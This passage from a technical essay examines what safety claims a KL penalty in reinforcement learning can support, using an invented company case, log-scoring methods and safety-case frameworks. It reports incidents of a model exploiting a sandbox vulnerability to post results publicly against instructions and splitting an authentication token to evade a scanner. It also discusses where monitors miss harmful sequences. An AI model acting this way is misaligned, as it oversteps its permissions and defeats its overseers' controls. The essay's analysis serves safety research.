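At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the union bound over 10,000 steps is 100%, which provides no guarantee. The real risk may be much lower, because most steps may offer no opportunity for harm. But if every step carried that risk independently, about 63% of runs would include at least one harmful step. To keep the bound for 10,000 steps at 1%, consensus sampling with R = 100 would need safe models whose average risk was one in 100 million per step. Ordinary testing couldn't establish that, because it would take about 300 million trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

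Likelihood-ratio caps accumulate faster still, because the ratios multiply. A cap of 2 per action allows a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 actions.

An operator could instead limit the ratio for the whole run. Software would keep a running total of the log ratios, much as the Mixtral experiment's built-in budget did for KL divergence. Once the total reached its limit, the software would make the agent follow the reference model. With a limit of log 100, no outcome of the run could become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference model in the same environment, however many steps the run took.

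Such a limit would stop the policy's changes from compounding, but the reference model's own risk would still accumulate. A risk of one in a million per step can reach 1% over 10,000 steps. If the limit allows the policy to multiply that risk by 100, the bound is back to 100%. A limit of log 2 would lower the bound to 2% but leave the trained policy very little room to act differently from the reference model.

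## Wording and testing a safety claim that cites the penalty

A KL penalty in training supports weaker claims than a limit that acts while the model runs, which can support a claim about what the deployed agent will do. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, and each one after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
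|---|---|---|---|
| The run used a stated penalty and ended at a stated divergence | Configuration, code version, saved reference weights, a measurement on the final weights | The record describes the model that the developer released | A later stage without the penalty, or a logged "kl" that compares two other models |
| On similar prompts, outputs stay statistically near the reference model's | Total divergence per output on new prompts, with a confidence interval and separate figures for each kind of prompt | Users send the same kinds of prompt in the same proportions, with the same tools and sampling rule | A missing kind of prompt, a new temperature, further fine-tuning |
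| On such prompts, a named harm has at most a stated probability | Samples from the released model, or its divergence plus the reference model's rate of harm | Testers can recognize the harm | A higher rate in a larger sample, or a disguised form that testers missed |
| The deployed agent is bounded | A limit that acts on every action before it takes effect, and tests of the whole system | Every route to the harm passes through the limit | A new tool or permission, a retry loop, a hole in the sandbox |

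The first claim is about the past, and a training record that contains the answers to the audit questions is enough to support it. Outsiders usually cannot check even this claim for closed models.

The penalty supports the second claim because it discourages large divergence during training. Most of the support comes from the measurement, though, and the measurement would be equally good evidence for a model trained with β at zero.

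For the third claim, the penalty helps only through the event bound, and testing the trained model directly usually gives a much lower limit. Suppose the divergence is 0.5 nats per answer and the reference model has produced 100 million answers without the harm. The event bound then limits the harm to 3.8% of the trained model's answers. Testers could support the same limit, at 95% confidence, with 77 harmless answers from the trained model. The event bound has one advantage over direct testing, because a single divergence covers every event. It could cover a harm that testers cannot recognize, if they had some other reason to think that the reference model rarely causes it.

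The fourth claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity, the limit and the conditions. Even then, the training penalty does not support it. Kaczér and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a penalty will improve behavior on unfamiliar prompts, but an expected improvement does not limit an agent's actions.

### An invented case

This example is invented. Larkfield trained a coding model by reinforcement learning on single-turn prompts, each asking for one piece of code. The reward included a penalty, with β set to 0.02, for KL divergence from a frozen copy of the company's supervised model. After training, Larkfield sampled one answer to each of 2,000 new prompts of the same kind. The divergence averaged 0.5 nats per answer (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.54), and the answers averaged 500 tokens. Larkfield also collected 10,000 answers each from the trained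 model and the supervised model, and found no command that deletes files outside the project folder.

Larkfield then gave the model a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer, and released it as an agent that can write 40,000 tokens in one run. The draft safety document contained this sentence:

> KL regularization constrains the agent to remain close to our safety-tested base model, which bounds the risk of destructive actions in deployment.

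Nearly every phrase overstates the evidence. The penalty discourages divergence during training but doesn't cap it, and nothing makes the agent "remain" near the base model afterward. Larkfield tested the base model on single answers without a shell, so "safety-tested" does not extend to an agent. "Bounds" comes without a number, and the bound would be too loose to be useful. If the agent kept diverging at 0.001 nats per token, the total over a full run would reach 40 nats, enough for an event to be certain even if the reference model produces it in only one run out of 10¹⁷.

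In a November paper, Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

Even on single-turn prompts, the event bound would only limit deletion commands to about 10% of answers. The 10,000 answers from the trained model give a limit of 0.03%, so the corrected version uses those and leaves out the KL calculation:

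> Larkfield trained this model with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) towards a frozen copy of its supervised model. On 2,000 new single-turn coding prompts, without tools and at temperature 1, the released model diverged from that copy by an average of 0.5 nats per answer (95% interval 0.46 to 0.54). In 10,000 answers to such prompts, it wrote no command that deletes files outside the project folder, so the rate on these prompts is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. These measurements do not cover long runs or shell use, and the penalty does not limit the agent's actions in deployment. Larkfield relies on file permissions to prevent deletions outside the project folder, and tests those permissions separately.

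A safety claim needs strong, separate evidence that the agent's permissions are enforced. In its July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up, and then submitted its work to a public project on GitHub.

### Scoring deployment logs under the reference model

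Larkfield's figure of 40 nats is a guess based on short answers. Anyone who has both models can replace a guess like this with a measurement from real runs.

1. Save each rollout as the exact tokens that the agent received and wrote, including its instructions, tool list and tool results. If the scaffold draws several samples and picks one, save the discarded samples as well.
2. Pass the same tokens through both models and record the probability that each gives to every token the agent wrote. Neither model generates anything.
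3. For each of those tokens, subtract the reference model's log probability from the agent's, and add up the differences over the rollout.
4. Average the totals over all rollouts. By the chain rule, this estimates the trajectory divergence.
5. Add up the differences within each step too, and list the steps with the largest ratios together with their text.

A step should include any reasoning that leads to a command. If the agent has just written that it will empty a cache, the reference model, given the same words, will probably also assign the command a high probability. The reasoning was the unusual part, so a score for the command alone would miss it.

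If the agent runs at a lower temperature, the software should apply that temperature to both models. If the sampler also cuts off unlikely tokens, the software should apply the cutoff only to the agent, because a cutoff on the reference model could give a logged token zero probability and make the ratio infinite.

The software can reduce the noise by calculating the exact divergence at each position instead of using only the token that the agent picked. This is possible because both models compute a probability for every possible next token.

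Suppose Larkfield scores 500 rollouts from the agent's first week. The total averages 60 nats per rollout (interval 58 to 62), 120 times the single-turn figure. A low total would have supported the second claim for the deployed agent on tasks like those in the logs. But at 60 nats, the event bound rules out almost none of the events anyone would worry about. The individual steps are more informative, as these three (also invented) show.

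| Step | Probability under the agent | Under the reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun only the tests that failed last time | 90% | 0.02% | 4,500 |
| Delete a package cache outside the project folder to free disk space | 9% | 0.01% | 900 |
| Make a file of passwords readable by every user | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |

A harmless and useful habit has the largest ratio. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach such habits, so a competent agent will have some large ratios. If the reference model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts and the agent completes it every time, the divergence on that task is at least 6.9 nats, even if the agent's methods are harmless. The second step is the harm that Larkfield named, and the file permissions should have blocked it. The third may be the most dangerous, but its ratio is close to 1 because the reference model has almost the same habit. Someone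 has to read the steps to tell these cases apart, because a list of the largest ratios would leave out the third.

Reviewing a list of single steps can also miss a harmful sequence. In another incident OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at runtime. OpenAI comments that each step can look acceptable on its own even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A rollout's total might reflect such a sequence, but it would not reveal the purpose. The purpose was explicit in the model's reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read the text would have had a better chance of catching it.

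The test usually misses rare events because logs contain only what has already happened. If the agent takes some action in one run out of 10,000, there is a 95% chance that the action appears in none of 500 rollouts. Larkfield could search for a particular action by inserting the command into logged contexts and measuring the probability each model assigns to it. That would cover only the wordings someone thought of, in situations the agent had already reached.

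The test measures divergence but does not limit it, because the software scores a deletion only after the files are gone. The same calculation would limit divergence at run time if Larkfield scored each step before it ran and added a rule for rejecting steps and a fallback.

### The penalty's place in a safety case

Developers increasingly present such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They require a case to address an outcome, such as a level of risk, and do not accept a good process as a substitute.

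In a sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues list fine-tuning with RLHF under scope, alongside the model's size and the public's access to it. Their evidence consists of evaluation results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system fail), expert consultation and forecasts of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. The KL penalty and its β are details of the training process, so on this pattern they belong in the description of the system, not the evidence. The sketch also sets a demanding objective, treating a risk as unacceptable if, in any year, the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The event bound cannot establish a limit that low from any divergence a training run is likely to report.

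The penalty also supports few of the arguments a safety case might use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds, the first being that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. A KL penalty cannot support that argument, because it only changes how likely a model is to do something. Buhl and colleagues expect cases for more capable systems to argue that safeguards are effective, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. The penalty could contribute a little to the latter argument if tests showed that it had improved the model's behavior.

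In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely too heavily on tests of the finished model, and they would give training decisions a larger role. They write that aerospace engineers can call a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. On this view, a developer planning a training run should record the penalty as a measure against a particular hazard.

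That would require more from the developer than a value of β. If the hazard were emergent misalignment, for instance, the developer could train the model with and without the penalty and compare the rates of misaligned answers, as Kaczér and colleagues did. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published case that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. Larkfield's draft similarly lacks an argument connecting a training penalty to destructive commands.

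The draft also leaves out most of the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around everything the designer is responsible for. They then state the conditions under which the argument applies, which they call the operational design domain. If the boundary is too small, the argument leaves out some risks. Larkfield's evidence covered a model answering single prompts, but the system it released also includes a shell, file permissions and a scaffold. Long doubts that these engineering methods transfer easily to highly capable AI, because applying them raises unanswered scientific questions, but Larkfield could widen its boundary to include these parts without answering them.

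### What developers and public bodies cite

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines for them. A KL penalty acts in this kind of training, so the guidelines would be a natural place to cite one.

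*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) describes OpenAI's technical guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognize that they are being tested. They should also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. (Such transcripts would also suit the scoring test if they preserved the exact tokens.) A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude deployment.

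The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes a process in which several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Neither account mentions a KL penalty or a reference model, though a news summary could easily leave out such a detail. OpenAI's July post on long-horizon models doesn't mention them either. After the incidents with the sandbox and the authentication token, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures, trained it further and added a monitor that reads whole trajectories. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. The replays provide evidence about outcomes in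 something close to the real setting, but they were few and OpenAI ran them itself. OpenAI may still have trained with a KL term, but a developer who bases a safety claim on one cannot cite these three accounts as precedent.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access to more systems in deployment. A KL penalty would fit into this scheme, if at all, as one of many influences on alignment, the protection OpenAI trusts least during training.

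Work from outside the companies is more general. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) covers five practices: filtering the pre-training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. A KL penalty would be a detail of post-training. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. Its plans therefore do not oblige a developer to disclose a KL term or to word a claim about one carefully.
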